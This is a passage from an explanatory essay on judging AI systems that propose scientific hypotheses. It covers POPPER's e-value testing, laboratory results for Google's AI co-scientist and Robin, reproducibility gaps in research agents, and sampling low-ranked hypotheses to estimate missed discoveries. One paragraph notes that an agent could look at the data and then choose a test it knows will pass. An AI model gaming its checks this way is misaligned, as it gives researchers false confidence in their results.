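If a hypothesis is false, the product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets everything on each round has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, no matter when they stop. The evidence for a false hypothesis, as measured by the product, likewise has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

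Suppose three rounds give p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09. The e-values are 2.5, 5 and 1.67, and their product is 20.8, so POPPER would accept the hypothesis with α = 0.05. The third test is not significant alone, but it raises the product from 12.5 to 20.8. If its p-value had been 0.64, the product would have fallen to 7.8, and the system would have needed more evidence.

POPPER's statistical guarantee depends on two conditions that an AI agent could easily break. First, each p-value must be valid given everything the agent has already seen, so the agent mustn't look at the data and then choose a test that it knows will succeed. Second, if the main hypothesis is false, the effect that each experiment looks for must also be absent. Suppose the hypothesis is that a gene raises blood pressure, and the agent tests whether the gene is active in the kidneys. The gene may well be active there even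 if it has no effect on blood pressure, and a tiny p-value would then support a false conclusion. POPPER uses a language model to screen out irrelevant experiments, so the guarantee depends partly on that model's judgment.

POPPER's developers tested it in six fields, including biology, economics and sociology. They shuffled data to create cases where the hypothesis was false. They report that the error rate stayed under control and that the system still detected many true hypotheses. On complex biological hypotheses, it performed about as well as human scientists in a tenth of the time. But shuffling breaks every real connection in the data, so it can't reproduce a database in which a false hypothesis has true but irrelevant consequences, as in the blood pressure example.

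The 5% limit also applies to each hypothesis separately. If POPPER examined the 1,000 hypotheses in the earlier example, it could still accept up to 48 false ones. Statisticians have adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values, but this version requires much more evidence. To accept 40 of 1,000 hypotheses with q = 0.05, each would need an e-value of at least 500 instead of 20.

### Results from laboratories

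Four numbers describe how well a system selects hypotheses for laboratory testing: the number it generated, the number it proposed, the number researchers tested and the number the tests confirmed. All four are available for few systems, and the figures for the AI co-scientist are among the clearest.

Google asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts picked five from its 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of the five slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. A further search for drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease found KIRA6, a compound that also worked on several lines of leukaemia cells.

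A second project looked for ways to treat scarring of the liver. The system suggested three types of protein to target, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. Gary Peltz's team at Stanford, which ran the experiments, also tested drugs against two targets it had chosen itself, and neither helped.

Three successes out of five is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true success rate from 15% to 95%. The experts' choice of five drugs from 30 may have contributed as much as the tournament did. These numbers also don't show how many of the other 25 drugs would have worked. Many cancer drugs slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish, so a random selection might also have produced some successes. Peltz's two targets provide a rare but very small comparison with another selector.

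A third project concerned how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had found the answer but had not yet published it, and the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first. This is good evidence that the system can rank a true hypothesis first, but it is a single case, and the researchers chose the question because they knew the answer.

*Nature* published a paper on a second system, Robin, at the same time. Nature Asia reports that Robin identified a process in retinal cells that a treatment could target and suggested a drug that nobody had proposed for the condition. The drug still needs preclinical and clinical testing. This result shows that Robin can find a promising drug, but estimating how often it does so also requires knowing how many of its suggested drugs failed.

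Systems that do their research entirely on computers are easier to inspect, but the records are often incomplete. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, most of them in computing. Of the 24, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Nine of the systems used their results to decide what to do next. Only one of those nine relied on results that anyone outside the loop had validated, and that system predates language models. Ding and colleagues warn that developers may have selected a reported result afterwards from many attempts.

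Confirmation can also be disputed. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, reported dozens of successes in 2023. Ding and colleagues note that others later questioned how it had identified the materials it made.

### Testing low-ranked hypotheses

A laboratory that tests only the top of a ranked list can measure the selector's precision but not how many true hypotheses it missed. Suppose a selector ranks 1,000 hypotheses, a laboratory tests the top 20, and six turn out to be true. If 30% of the other 980 are also true, the selector's 30% success rate is no better than random choice would achieve on average.

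If a selector picks 20 of 1,000 hypotheses and six are true, the laboratory can estimate how many true ones the selector missed by testing a random sample of the other 980. If the laboratory tests 49 and one is true, then about 20 of the 980 are probably true. In that case the selector raised the success rate from about 2% to 30%, which is very useful, but it found only six of roughly 26 true hypotheses. If instead 15 of the 49 are true, the selector did no better than random choice, and the laboratory should stop paying for it.

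The estimate of how many true hypotheses the selector missed is rough. Finding one among 49 is compatible with a rate of up to about 11%, which would mean more than 100 among the 980. Errors in the tests also matter more here because the count is multiplied by 20. At the 5% significance level, two or three of the 49 would pass by chance even if all were false, giving an estimate of about 50 missed hypotheses when there were none. Each apparent success therefore needs a second, independent experiment. The people running the tests shouldn't know which hypotheses ranked highly, since they might give those more attempts or interpret their borderline results more generously.

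Most of these tests will fail, and in the example they would more than triple the number of experiments. A laboratory can reduce the cost by using a cheaper test for both groups, such as a quick screen on cells, or by sampling more heavily from hypotheses that narrowly missed selection and adjusting the estimate for the uneven sampling. It can also spread the tests over several projects that use the same selector.

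Developers can use the results to improve the selector as well as measure it. If a developer retrains a selector only on the hypotheses it chose, the selector can learn that some of its choices were bad, but not that a type of hypothesis it always rejects is often true. DeBardeleben recommends that automated laboratories record rejected and failed proposals, including the conditions of each experiment, so that later systems don't repeat the work.

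DeBardeleben also suggests reserving part of a laboratory's capacity for experiments that could overturn an assumption shared by the top-ranked hypotheses. These hypotheses may all look plausible but depend on the same mistake, such as assuming that a disease begins in one particular organ. A random sample of the rejected hypotheses may not challenge that assumption, since the same system generated them all. Using several models with different starting points might supply experiments that do, though models that share training data can also share the assumption.
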